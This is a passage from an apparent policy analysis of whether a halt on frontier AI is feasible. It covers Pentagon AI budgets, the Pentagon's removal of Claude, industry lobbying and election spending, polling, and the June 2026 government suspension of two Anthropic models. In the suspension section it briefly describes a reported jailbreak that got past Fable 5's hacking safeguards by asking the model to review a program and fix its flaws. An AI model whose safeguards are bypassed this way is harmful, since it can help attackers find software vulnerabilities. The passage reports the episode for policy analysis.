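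Outsiders can count the money that defense budgets label as AI or autonomy, the value of contracts, the suppliers cleared for classified networks, and the people who use the tools.

### Budget lines

The Pentagon's budget request for fiscal year 2027 includes about $54.6 billion for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, an office that develops and buys drones, out of a total of $1.5 trillion (3.6%). That is roughly 240 times the group's 2026 budget of about $225 million, but only about four times the $13.4 billion requested for autonomy across the whole department in 2026. The second comparison is still loose, because it sets one office against all the armed services.

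The $54.6 billion is also only a request. The Pentagon put all but about $1 billion of it into a separate bill that needs its own vote in Congress.

Most of this spending has little to do with frontier AI. Drone budgets pay for airframes, motors and explosives, and the software that steers a drone or recognizes a tank is usually a small specialized model that would keep working through a halt. But a chatbot that analysts use every day may be funded from an ordinary software budget, with no AI label. Total spending on "autonomy" could therefore double without changing what the armed forces would lose in a halt.

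In November 2026 the Pentagon renamed its chief AI office the "Super Intelligence Office" but kept its mission, programs and open solicitations the same, according to Military AI's *Pentagon Renames Chief AI Office the 'Super Intelligence Office'* (2026). Anyone who tracks military AI by searching budget documents for keywords will have to correct for such name changes.

Britain has promised much less. Its 2025 Strategic Defence Review promised more than £1 billion for a Digital Targeting Web, a network meant to pass a target spotted by one unit to whichever weapon is best placed to hit it. The British defense budget is a little over £60 billion a year, so £1 billion would be under 2% of it even if it were all spent in one year. Here too, only part of the money is for AI, because such a network also needs sensors and data links.

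### Contracts and cleared suppliers

In July 2025 the Pentagon announced awards of up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google and xAI, a month after OpenAI received one of the same size. These figures are ceilings, the most the government may spend under each agreement. When the Pentagon signed OpenAI's agreement, it obligated, or legally committed, about $2 million, or 1% of the ceiling. The four ceilings total $800 million, but actual spending could be far lower.

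A contract ceiling can also understate a supplier's role. Much of the military's use of Claude ran through the Maven Smart System, a platform for intelligence analysis and targeting built by the data company Palantir. Air Force Times puts the potential value of Palantir's Maven-related contracts at more than $1 billion. Because those contracts are in Palantir's name, a search for Anthropic's contracts would miss the system where Claude mattered most.

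The number of cleared suppliers is hard to interpret. Until early 2026, Anthropic provided the only AI system that could run in the Pentagon's classified cloud (Tiron, 2026, *Pentagon Notifies Lawmakers Anthropic Is a Supply-Chain Risk*). By May 2026 the Pentagon had agreements with eight companies for its classified networks: Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, Oracle, Reflection AI and SpaceX, which by then owned xAI. Several of these mainly sell chips or cloud computing, so the military gained fewer than eight substitutes for Anthropic's Claude. With more suppliers, the armed forces can more easily drop any one of them, but they will probably also use frontier AI for more things.

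### Users

In December 2025, the Pentagon opened GenAI.mil, a portal that gives its workforce commercial AI models, starting with Google's Gemini. At the end of August 2026, the Pentagon added ChatGPT and Grok, making them available to 3 million military and civilian workers (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access*).

Reports differ on how many of them use it. James Mazol, a senior official, said on September 22 that 1.7 million people had used the portal and that about half a million seemed to use generative AI nearly every day (Harper 2026, *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’*). Two days later, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham 2026) reported a weekly figure higher than Mazol's total. The two figures can't both be right if they count the same thing. Mazol's may have been old, since *GenAI.mil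 records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions* (Kelley 2026) gave nearly the same number in early July. The weekly figure may also count some people twice.

The daily figure has also caused confusion. *The Pentagon's AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million* (Constantin, 2026) reports 1.5 million "daily users" in June, three times the number Mazol gave for September. It also dates the 80,000 to the portal's launch, but Mazol used that number for everyone in the department who was using generative AI when the second Trump administration took office, almost a year earlier. The growth was therefore slower than the headline implies.

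Half a million near-daily users would be about a sixth of the workforce, but the portal mostly serves office work. *Pentagon officials boast of using AI to generate Congress reports* (Hale, 2026) describes officials encouraging staff to use it for reports to Congress. One official complained to a reporter in September that GenAI.mil could not reach an email inbox or build agents, and that 20 minutes with Claude at home produced as much as four hours on government systems. Other staff had apparently managed to build agents, since the Pentagon counted 100,000 of them in April, but losing the portal would change little for that official.

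Maven has more than 100,000 users, a small fraction of GenAI.mil's total, but losing it would affect military operations directly.

### The removal of Claude

Claude entered classified work after November 2024, when Anthropic, Palantir and Amazon Web Services announced that they would offer it to intelligence and defense agencies. It became popular with staff, who used it to search large datasets and write software. Analysts also used it inside Maven to interpret satellite images and drone footage.

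In March 2026 Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official, told Scientific American that Claude worked more like a chatbot on top of existing software than like an agent acting alone (*How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*). It had no link to anything that could fire a weapon. That places it at the advice level on the ladder of integration used for critical services.

Advice can still matter a great deal in a war. In *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, Kane and Chaudhry (2026) argue that the campaign against Iran showed that AI is central to American warfighting, citing Central Command's use of Claude through Maven. Capital Brief reports that Maven supplied targets and ranked them in real time during that campaign.

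The dispute began early in 2026, when the Pentagon asked Anthropic to permit use of its products for "all lawful purposes". Anthropic refused to allow two uses, mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. On February 27 President Trump told federal agencies to stop using the company's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared it a supply-chain risk, a label normally reserved for companies from hostile countries. The formal designation followed in early March. Hegseth gave Anthropic six months to hand over its services to another provider, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Bars Anthropic Products From Agencies, Contractors* (2026). The United States and Israel attacked Iran on February 28, so the Pentagon had to replace Anthropic's products while using them in a war.

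Opinions differed on how long this would take. A source close to Palantir told Scientific American that swapping one model for another was simple, but Palantir would have to rebuild parts of Maven because many of its prompts and workflows came from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Any replacement would also need security approval. Joe Saunders, who runs the defense contractor RunSafe Security, estimated that certifying a replacement system could take 12 to 18 months.

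Users would also have to relearn their work, because each model makes its own kinds of mistakes. People who had learned where to double-check Claude would not yet know where its successor failed, and Kahn worried that they would trust the new model too much at first.

Many staff did not want to switch. A Pentagon technologist told Reuters that some were "slow-rolling" the change because they were still building workflows with Claude. The chief information officer of one federal agency planned to delay, hoping the two sides would settle. Others obeyed because, as one official put it, "no one wants to end their career over this". In some offices, people went back to searching data by hand with tools such as Microsoft Excel.

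Other parts of the military moved quickly. By March 20 the Marine Corps had ruled out using Claude in Maven, one of its colonels told Rozouvan and Barton (*US Marine Corps will not be using Claude AI LLMs*). In the summer the Air Force Research Laboratory told its contractors to find and remove all Anthropic products by September 1, according to TechNews' *封殺速度加快，美空軍內部下令全面移除 Anthropic 期限比五角大廈還早* (2026).

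In August a federal judge in San Francisco struck down a second designation, made under a different law, and blocked Trump's government-wide ban. On September 25 an appeals court in Washington upheld the main designation by two votes to one (Defense News, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). In October 17 former officials asked that court to reconsider, warning that the ruling would threaten all defense contractors (Vincent, *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider*, 2026). While the case was open, staff who hoped to get Claude back had a reason to wait. A halt would probably meet the same kind of delay if its legality were in doubt.

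On September 10 Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, said that about 90% of the classified work had moved to other models and that the rest would follow by the end of the month (Vincent 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). On October 5 a Pentagon official told the BBC that the department had stopped using Anthropic's products. That was 220 days after Hegseth's announcement and more than a month past the deadline.

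### The dispute over Maven

Michael also said that all the Maven and Palantir work had moved "months ago". The BBC's sources, mostly anonymous former officials and contractors, disagreed. According to Genbeta's *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026), they said that the military used Claude for analysis, intelligence gathering and operations against Iran until late September. Genbeta also reports that Claude was still in Maven more than a month after the deadline. *不配合「所有合法用途」 美國防部「完全停用」Anthropic Claude AI工具* (吳, 2026) summarizes the same BBC report but says the use continued until early October.

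Each side has a reason to slant its account. Michael led the failed negotiations with Anthropic and would look better if the switch had gone smoothly. The contractors had built systems on Claude, and a former official told the BBC that such tools are "not plug and play" and that removing them is painful. Both accounts could be partly true. Palantir may have changed Maven's main model in the spring or summer while some commands kept older workflows that still used Claude. Records of which model answered each request would settle the matter, but they are classified.

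If Michael is right, the Pentagon finished the hardest part, replacing the model in its main targeting platform, within a few months during a war, but if the BBC's sources are right, that took the full seven months. Both accounts end at about the same date, so the overall figure of seven months is fairly reliable.

### What the removal measured

Ending the tie was more disruptive than the minor change of supplier that the contract's value suggested. The Pentagon had to rework its main targeting platform and spend months in court, and Anthropic says the designation cost it billions of dollars in lost business. But the work was over by October, while statements by contractors and staff in March had suggested it would run into 2027.

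Several things may explain why the forecasts were too gloomy. The Pentagon approves its own systems, so it can review urgent cases first. Saunders was describing formal certification, and tasks may have moved to a new model before certification was complete. Anthropic also did not obstruct the change. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had offered a "smooth transition" and did not want troops to lose important tools in the middle of a war, according to Fortune (2026). The switch would have been harder if the supplier had cut off access overnight.

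The competitors also improved. In March a contractor complained that Grok often gave inconsistent answers to the same query. In September Michael claimed that Maven's users much preferred the newer versions of ChatGPT to Claude and found Grok faster than both. Michael is not a neutral judge, but a model released in the summer could well have been better than the one available when the order came.

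None of this shows that the armed forces could give up AI in seven months. Hegseth ordered Anthropic to hand its services to another provider, and the replacements were OpenAI, Google and xAI. The case shows that the armed forces can readily substitute one frontier model for another (a high elasticity of substitution, in the terms used earlier), but it is almost no evidence of how readily they could replace frontier models with anything else. A shutdown would require that second kind of substitution, because it would remove Claude and all its replacements on the same day.

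The closest test of that comes from the offices that returned to Excel, where some people could still do the work by hand a few weeks after losing the tool. But nobody has published how many did so, how much slower they were or whether they made more mistakes. Querying a dataset by hand is also easier than keeping up by hand with the flow of images in an air campaign. Units could supply the missing figures by planning the same operation with and without frontier models, in drills like those described for critical services, and a series of these drills would measure dependence better than any budget line.

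The case does offer some evidence about political feasibility. The government overrode its own staff in wartime, so reluctance among users is not enough to stop a determined leadership. But that leadership wanted fewer limits on military AI. The appeals court's majority took seriously Hegseth's warning about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing operations to fail. A government-ordered shutdown would deliberately cause the same kind of disruption, so the officials who forced Claude out would be among the first to oppose it.

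### Rivalry between armed forces

Defense officials can have more influence over a decision to halt than their share of AI spending suggests. Even the whole $54.6 billion request is about a tenth of what Goldman Sachs expects companies to invest in AI in the United States this year. But the value of a weapon depends partly on what the other side has, so an army that gives up AI when its rival doesn't may lose a war, whereas a bank that gives it up loses some efficiency. Defense officials can also cite secret intelligence that their opponents in the debate can't check.

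*Pentagon won't pause pursuit of AI, CIO Sherman says* (Demarest, 2023) reports that the Pentagon's chief information officer, John Sherman, answered "No" in May 2023, when some researchers and technology leaders were calling for a six-month pause. The military had hardly any frontier AI in use then, so its opposition can't have come from dependence on the tools. In September 2026, after adoption had grown enormously, the Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, took the same position, calling "unilateral disarmament" the wrong response to calls for a slowdown. This suggests that fear of falling behind, chiefly behind China, whose armed forces are also buying AI, matters more than the number of users.

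It also means a training ban could meet strong military resistance, even though it would leave every existing system running. Michael thinks relying on a single supplier is a mistake because its model might not have "kept up with the frontier". A military that thinks this way would see today's model as useful mainly as long as the enemy's is no better.

The argument loses much of its force if the rival stops as well. Suppose a year of progress gives a country a military advantage worth *g*. If it halts alone while its rival continues, it falls behind by *g*. If both halt, neither falls behind. If both agree to halt but there is a probability *p* that the rival cheats without being caught, the expected loss is

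*p* × *g*

Suppose *g* is 10 and the country values the reduction in danger from a joint halt at 2. With weak inspections and *p* at 50%, the expected loss is 5, so the country should refuse the halt. With good inspections and *p* at 5%, the expected loss is 0.5, so it should accept. The numbers are invented, but the answer depends on how well each side can check the other, and the calculation doesn't include the size of the armed forces' AI budget.

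History partly supports this. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 had no inspections, and the Soviet Union ran a huge secret weapons program in breach of it. Nuclear arms treaties did have inspections, and the American stockpile fell from about 31,000 warheads in 1967 to fewer than 4,000, despite the budgets and careers that depended on it. But not all of those cuts came from treaties, and both countries kept enough warheads to deter each other. Such a reduction is easier for an army to accept than giving up a technology whose future value is unknown.

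The simple calculation leaves out some obstacles. A joint training ban freezes the gap between the two sides, which suits the leader better than the follower. A joint shutdown hurts whichever side has built more of its operations around AI, which may well be the United States. Other countries might stay outside the agreement. AI also has military uses, such as planning repairs and supplies, that save money whatever the rival does, so the rival's halt would not make up for losing those savings.

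Military use would also be hard to exempt from a shutdown. A government could let hospitals keep their models for a year or two without alarming other countries. But if it exempted its armed forces, a rival would have little reason to stay in the agreement, because the models that rival feared most would still be running.

Verification may also get harder as military use spreads. Mazol said that frontier models would move onto the Pentagon's secret and top-secret networks and into its special access programs, which are even more restricted. The computers there will mostly run finished models, which a training ban would allow. But a foreign inspector would want proof that nobody was training a new model on them, and these are the sites governments are least willing to open. The share of a country's AI chips at such sites would be a more useful indicator than its defense budget for AI, but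 no government publishes that share.

Arms inspectors have dealt with a similar problem. Under the 1991 START treaty, they could count the warheads on a missile while covers hid the warheads' design. Inspections of data centers would have to show how many chips a site holds and whether they are training a large model, without revealing what the military is using them for.

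## How strong are the AI industry's lobby and its opponents?

Defense officials can oppose a halt from inside the government, while AI companies mostly have to rely on lobbying and election spending. These companies spend much less on lobbying than the drug industry does. In the November 2026 midterms, groups that wanted stricter AI rules outspent groups that wanted lighter ones. But much of the money for stricter rules came from an AI company, and none of the biggest spenders was campaigning for a halt.

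### How lobbying totals are made

Under the Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995, a company with its own lobbyists must report every quarter how much it spent lobbying the federal government. Outside lobbying firms report how much each client paid them. Journalists and watchdog groups add up the amounts in these reports.

Lobbying reports contain little more than a total and a list of topics. Anthropic's *Lobbying Report* (2026) for the second quarter lists seven issue areas, including defense, energy, health care and labor, but the form has only one line for expenses, so outsiders can't tell how much the company spent lobbying on AI safety rules and how much on Pentagon procurement.

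Companies also don't have to say on the lobbying form whether they support or oppose a bill. Anthropic, for example, listed the Chip Security Act, which would make exported AI chips easier to locate. Barnett's plan for a halt relies on that kind of tracking. If one company lobbied for the bill and another against it, both would count toward the total for "AI lobbying".

The totals also leave out a lot of spending. Trade associations file their own reports, and most advertising and grants to think tanks don't count as lobbying. Issue One's *Reeling From Major Lawsuit Losses, Big Tech Injects Huge Sums* (2026) reports $20 million in lobbying spending by eleven technology companies and their trade associations in the first quarter of 2026.

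Adding up the reports can also count money twice, because a lobbying firm reports its fee as income and the client includes the same fee in its expenses. POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* puts the combined spending of OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia at about $7.5 million in the third quarter of 2026, 23% more than in the second, which implies about $6.1 million for the second quarter. But the three companies' own figures for that quarter, reported in *OpenAI Anthropic surge to record lobbying spending ahead of midterms*, total only $4.4 million. Double counting of outside fees could explain the difference, though POGO may have used a wider definition.

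### The latest totals

The largest technology companies still spend far more on lobbying than the AI developers. The 2025 figures below come mostly from *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying*. The 2026 figures come from several reports on the quarterly filings, including Digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet* and Gold's (2026) *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*.

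| Company | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | $26.3 million | $5.9 million in the third quarter |
| Amazon | $17.9 million | |
| Alphabet (Google) | $13.1 million | About $6.5 million in the first half |
| Microsoft | $9.4 million | About $5 million in the first half |
| Nvidia | $4.9 million | $1.25 million in the second quarter |
| Anthropic | $3.1 million | $3.5 million in the first half |
| OpenAI | | $2.2 million in the first half |

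Meta spent more on lobbying in 2025 than any other company in any industry, but it also lobbies on social media and children's safety, so its total is a poor measure of how much it lobbies on AI. Google and Microsoft spent about as much in the first half of 2026 as in earlier years, while OpenAI nearly doubled its spending and Anthropic nearly tripled its own.

Drug and health-product makers spent roughly $380 million on federal lobbying in 2024, according to OpenSecrets, which tracks money in American politics. The five companies in the table that spent the most in 2025 spent a total of $71.5 million, less than a fifth as much. At the third-quarter rate POGO reported, OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia would together spend $30 million in a year, about a twelfth of the drug and health-product makers' total.

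Counting every organization that lobbies on AI makes the AI lobby look bigger. OpenSecrets found 458 such organizations in 2023 and 648 in 2024. Lobbyists received almost $130 million for AI-related work in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Companies Spend Record Amount on Lobbying* (2026). These figures can include a hospital chain that wants Medicare to pay for AI tools, or a union that wants limits on them, so they are a better measure of the attention AI gets in Washington than of AI companies' strength.

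The companies could easily afford to spend more on lobbying. Anthropic's second-quarter lobbying came to less than 0.02% of its revenue for the quarter. If Congress seriously considered a halt, the company could spend ten times as much and still use less than 0.2% of that revenue, so its current budget is a poor measure of how hard it could fight.

### Money in the 2026 midterms

Most of the industry's election money went through super PACs, political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) found that AI companies, executives and investors had given over $180 million to such committees and to groups that hide their donors. Much less reached the races for Congress; *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026) cites a count of $79 million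 across 68 seats.

Leading the Future, the main pro-industry network, wants light regulation and a single national rulebook that overrides state laws. The venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, gave another $25 million. Leading the Future's largest rival, Public First, wants stronger safeguards, and Anthropic gave $40 million to the nonprofit behind it. Two newer groups, Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together, try to make AI money a liability for any politician who benefits from it. *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) puts spending at $27.9 million by the pro-industry side and $44.4 million by the groups that want stricter rules.

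The most expensive fight was a Democratic primary in New York in June. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, a state legislator who had co-written New York's AI safety law, and Public First spent about $15 million to support him. Bores lost even though Public First spent more. But the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety (Stan 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*), so the industry may have gained little.

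In November, Leading the Future lost close races in South Carolina, Montana and North Carolina. It spent the most on Darline Graham, a Senate candidate in South Carolina whose opponent called her "Data Center Darline". The amount is uncertain. Gage gives $3.2 million, based on federal records; White (2026), in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*, gives nearly $4.1 million; and Sataua gives $4.8 million for Leading the Future and an allied group combined.

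Public First's results are more useful for judging the effect of the money, because it backed candidates of both parties. The Democrats it backed won and the Republicans mostly lost, in a year when Democrats took more than 40 House seats from Republicans. In one Florida district, it spent $857,000 on a Republican who lost to a Democrat backed by Leading the Future with $260,000. The candidate's party predicted these results much better than the source or amount of the money.

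The same caution applies to Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together. Between them, the two groups targeted ten people, nine of them Republicans, and all ten lost. The total is eleven if the Ohio senator both groups targeted is counted twice.

Win rates can also make the industry look stronger than it is. White says super PACs give small sums to candidates who are almost certain to win, partly to buy goodwill and partly to raise their own win rates. The goodwill could still matter when Congress votes. A super PAC can also influence politicians it never spends against if they fear it might. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. If politicians come to agree with him, that fear will fade, which would support Barnett's view that company influence is reversible. Leading the Future still has more than $20 million and says it is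 preparing for 2028.

### Does lobbying change policy?

The best-known study of this question is *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009), by the political scientists Frank Baumgartner, Jeffrey Berry and colleagues. They sampled lobbyists at random from the disclosure reports and asked what each had most recently worked on. This gave them 98 issues, whereas earlier researchers had often picked famous fights, which are unusual. They interviewed more than 300 lobbyists and officials, grouped everyone who wanted the same outcome into a "side", and compared the sides' money, members and allies. They then followed each issue for up to four years, under Presidents Clinton and Bush.

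Policy had not changed on about 60% of the issues by the end. The side that spent more on lobbying or gave more to campaigns won only about half the time. Support from senior government officials was a much better predictor. When policy did change, the change was usually large.

The study does not conclude that money is useless. Existing policy reflects past victories by powerful groups, so a rich group often only needs to defend it. Most sides also include both rich and poor members, which makes their total resources more equal. The study covers only issues that someone was already lobbying on, so it misses proposals that nobody dared to make. It also predates super PACs.

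Lobbying seems to work better on narrow questions that few voters notice. Richter, Samphantharak and Timmons (2009) found in *Lobbying and Taxes* that companies that lobbied more paid lower effective tax rates the following year. AI companies might therefore have more influence over a training ban's computing threshold and exemptions than over whether Congress passes one, but a threshold set ten times too high could make the ban almost ineffective.

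AI policy fits the main finding well so far. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill with a provision that would have stopped states from enforcing their own AI laws for ten years. Many technology companies wanted the provision, but it would have changed existing policy, and on July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. The margin exaggerates the opposition, because a compromise had collapsed the day before and even the provision's chief supporter, Ted Cruz, then voted to drop it. The industry was also divided, with Anthropic opposing the provision.

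Republican leaders then tried to add a similar provision to the annual defense bill and failed again. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. The industry thus got from the president part of what Congress had refused it, though an executive order cannot repeal a state law.

The industry also benefits because blocking a new policy is easier than passing one. In September 2026, Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). A halt would be a far bigger change than either bill. Its supporters would have to win in both chambers and at the White House, while the industry could stop it at any one of them. The 99 to 1 vote is therefore weak evidence that Congress could pass a halt. That vote rejected something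 the industry wanted, which is easier than passing something it opposes.

### Public support for a halt

Most American adults think AI is developing too fast, according to an AP-NORC poll published in October 2026. In April 2023, just after an open letter called for a six-month pause, 69% of Americans polled by YouGov supported one. In 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which had organized the letter, reported that 64% of Americans thought nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is proven safe, or ever.

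Respondents can tell a pollster they support a halt without giving anything up. Many retirement accounts hold AI shares, so a better poll would ask whether respondents would still want a halt if their retirement savings fell by a tenth. It would also ask about a training ban and a shutdown separately, and pollsters would repeat it every few months with the same wording.

How much voters care is as important as what they prefer. In a *New York Times*/Siena poll cited in *Was this the AI election?* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), fewer than 0.5% named AI or data centers as the most important issue for their vote. Yet in an NBC exit poll that Gage cites, 56% of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor. In the first poll, people could name any issue but only one was recorded, while the second had a question specifically about AI. The polls can both be right if many voters care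 about AI but care more about something else. A politician could then win some votes by supporting a halt, but probably not enough to offset the votes lost if voters blamed the halt for a recession.

On November 3, voters opposed data centers in 40 of 41 local ballot measures across ten states, almost half of them in Ohio. The industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota. These votes had consequences, so they are better evidence than a poll, and they show that the industry often can't protect its investments even locally.

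Local votes against data centers are much weaker evidence of support for a halt. In a Gallup poll, 70% of Americans opposed AI data centers in their area, mainly because of the environment and their quality of life. Someone who objects to the noise and the electricity bill may not mind the same data center two counties away. Campaigners also choose where to hold these votes, and presumably prefer places where they expect to win. Enough local bans could still slow the growth of computing power by making sites scarce, whatever the voters' reasons.

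The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, comes closer to a halt on frontier AI. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026), the bill would outlaw AI far more capable than humans, along with systems that show certain warning signs, and would pause advanced AI development. It has not become law and will lapse when the current Congress ends in January unless its sponsors reintroduce it.

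Casar's party will then control the House, and in November he named a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, as a priority. He may think the narrower bill can pass, or he may have given up on the wider one for now. Either bill would need President Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in both chambers to override his veto. In September, Trump called warnings about AI safety a "hoax". No bill can reach two-thirds without Republican votes, so the number of Republican cosponsors would be a better indicator than the total number.

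Some pressure for restraint also comes from state government and from the AI companies themselves. Florida has tried to bar OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety guardrails. Anthropic's Dario Amodei called in September for the industry to slow down, and OpenAI joined the pledge and paused training of its most capable models. A company can end a voluntary pause whenever it likes, so it falls short of a halt, and companies may offer one to avoid a law. But a voluntary pause still weakens the industry's argument that pausing is impossible.

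### Why rising lobbying is hard to interpret

A company lobbies against a bill when the lobbying reduces its expected loss by more than it costs. Suppose a ban would cost a company *V*, the chance that the ban passes is *p*, and a lobbying campaign costing *c* would cut that chance in half. The campaign is worth paying for if

½ × *p* × *V* > *c*

Suppose *V* is $100 billion and *c* is $10 million. If the chance of a ban, *p*, is one in 100,000, the campaign saves an expected $500,000 and isn't worth its cost. If *p* is one in 100, the campaign saves an expected $500 million and is well worth it. The company therefore spends more when a ban becomes more likely, but it would also spend more if *p* stayed the same and it had more to lose, since *V* grows with revenue and investment. A rise in *p* would suggest that the window is opening, while a rise in *V* would suggest that it is closing.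 Lobbying spending would increase in both cases, so the total doesn't show which one rose.

The numbers are invented, but they also illustrate why low lobbying spending can be a bad sign for supporters of a halt. If an industry is so powerful that no one proposes to restrict it, it has no reason to hire lobbyists to defend itself.

Both explanations probably apply to AI. Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026) links Anthropic's growing engagement with the administration to export controls that the government imposed on the company in June. The nonprofit American Action Forum, which POGO cites, lists at least 99 AI bills in the current Congress and classes about half of them as aimed at reducing harm. These are signs of a growing threat. But lobbyists and policy experts cited by Digi.no say the industry is also building a more permanent presence in Washington,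 which could outlast the current disputes.

### Net measures

Both sides can gain strength at once, so it makes more sense to measure which side wins. One could list every bill that at least one leading AI developer publicly supported or opposed, and record each developer's position and what happened to the bill.

| Contest | Who wanted the change | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 1047, a safety bill (2024) | Safety advocates | Passed, then vetoed by the governor |
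| Ban on state AI laws (July 2025) | Much of the industry | Removed by the Senate, 99 to 1 |
| California's SB 53, a milder safety bill (September 2025) | Safety advocates and Anthropic | Became law |
| Ban on state AI laws in the defense bill (late 2025) | Much of the industry | Left out |
| New York's RAISE Act (December 2025) | Safety advocates | Became law after the governor weakened it |
| Fast-tracking two federal safety bills (September 2026) | Safety advocates | Blocked by Republican senators |

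Existing policy survived in four of the six cases, close to the 60% that Baumgartner and colleagues found, although six famous cases are not a random sample. The two bills that became law were both milder than their supporters first wanted. A count of bills passed would not show this, so the record should include what each bill lost before it passed.

A list of AI laws should also include how much each law burdens the industry. SB 53 is a light burden because it mainly requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. Passing twenty such laws would not show that a state could pass a training ban. The most informative laws would be those passed over the objections of most leading developers that stop a company from doing something profitable, such as releasing a finished model. The United States has not yet passed a federal law of that kind for frontier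 AI. The first one would be stronger evidence that a halt is politically feasible than another year of lobbying reports, particularly if it survived the next change of government.

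## What happened when access to AI models was withdrawn?

On June 12, 2026, an order from the US Commerce Department led Anthropic to switch off two finished frontier models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, for all its customers, three days after launching them. The government needed no new law to do this.

When a model is withdrawn, we can see how its users manage without it, which is more direct evidence of dependence on AI than surveys or spending. Such evidence comes from the June suspension, Italy's ban on ChatGPT in 2023, ordinary outages, and volunteers who gave up AI for a study. In most of these cases, as when the Pentagon removed Claude, other AI tools stayed available, so we can learn more from them about losing one model than about losing them all.

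### The June 2026 suspension

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are versions of the same model. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the general public with safeguards against misuse for hacking, and Mythos 5 to a smaller group with some of those safeguards removed. It introduced both on June 9, according to VPN Central's *Anthropic Blocks Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access After US Government Directive*.

The government used export controls, which restrict who may receive a technology. Its order covered every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a law firm's guide for clients, calls this the first known American use of export controls against a particular frontier model. The order did not cover American users, but The Hacker News' *Anthropic Restores Claude Fable 5 After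 U.S. Lifts Jailbreak-Linked Export Controls* (2026) explains that Anthropic cut everyone off because the order took effect immediately and the company had no reliable way to check every user's nationality.

The US government cited national security as its reason. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the letter arrived at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon and gave no details. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The company said the technique amounted to asking the model to read a specific program and fix its flaws. It said this had turned up a few minor, already known vulnerabilities that other public models could also find.

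Anthropic complied but objected that applying the same standard to every developer would "essentially halt all new model deployments". It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, though only through a fair and transparent process set out in law. Anthropic was defending its own product, but its point about other developers is plausible, since it doubts that anyone can yet build a model that resists every jailbreak.

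The government let selected government organizations use Mythos 5 again on June 26 and lifted the controls on both models on June 30. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said officials had spent two weeks working with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests, Fortune (2026) reports. Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models* says Anthropic also strengthened the safeguards. Fable 5 returned on July 1, but it now passed some routine tasks, including coding and debugging, to the older Claude Opus 4.8, according to RANE (2026), so some customers had less access to Fable 5 than before.

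The episode is good evidence that a government can act fast. Using powers it already had, the government took a leading developer's best models off the market within hours and obtained changes to them within three weeks. Of the three kinds of halt, this came closest to a ban on releases, though it was very short and applied only to Anthropic, which could still train new models.

The next order of this kind might cut off fewer people. Americans lost access only because Anthropic couldn't tell them apart from foreigners. The law firm Greenberg Traurig now advises companies to consider whether they need to check the nationality of their AI users. If developers build such checks, American customers would keep access under the same order.

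The suspension is much weaker evidence of how disruptive losing AI would be. Nobody could have come to depend on Fable 5 in three days, and Opus 4.8 stayed available, so most customers went back to what they had used the week before. Companies whose software automatically adopts the newest model had more to do. Greenberg Traurig told them to find every tool that called the suspended models, even indirectly, and to check their contracts and data rules before sending the work elsewhere. That could take far longer than changing a model's name in a program, but the firm gives no figures for how many companies had to do it or how long they took.

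Anthropic's revenue doesn't show a large loss either. The suspension fell almost entirely in the second quarter of 2026, when the company's revenue more than doubled. Revenue might have grown faster without the order, but a quarterly total can't show whether it would have.

Early reactions were mostly predictions. Anthropic had recently filed confidentially for a stock market listing, and Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, thought investors might doubt whether the company could stay at the frontier if the government kept singling it out. Kahn also quotes the AI critic Gary Marcus, who expected Chinese-born researchers to leave American labs for China. The policy expert Dean Ball mocked an order that kept America's best models from Britain, but suggested that people worried about extinction might welcome it for slowing AI down.

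### Italy's ban on ChatGPT

Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT over privacy concerns at the end of March 2023, and OpenAI cut off users there until April 28. Economists measured the effect on programmers through GitHub, a site where developers store and share code and which records their public activity. They compared Italy with nearby countries that kept ChatGPT:

effect = (change in Italy) − (change in the comparison countries)

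The result is reliable only if Italian developers would otherwise have followed the same trend as the others.

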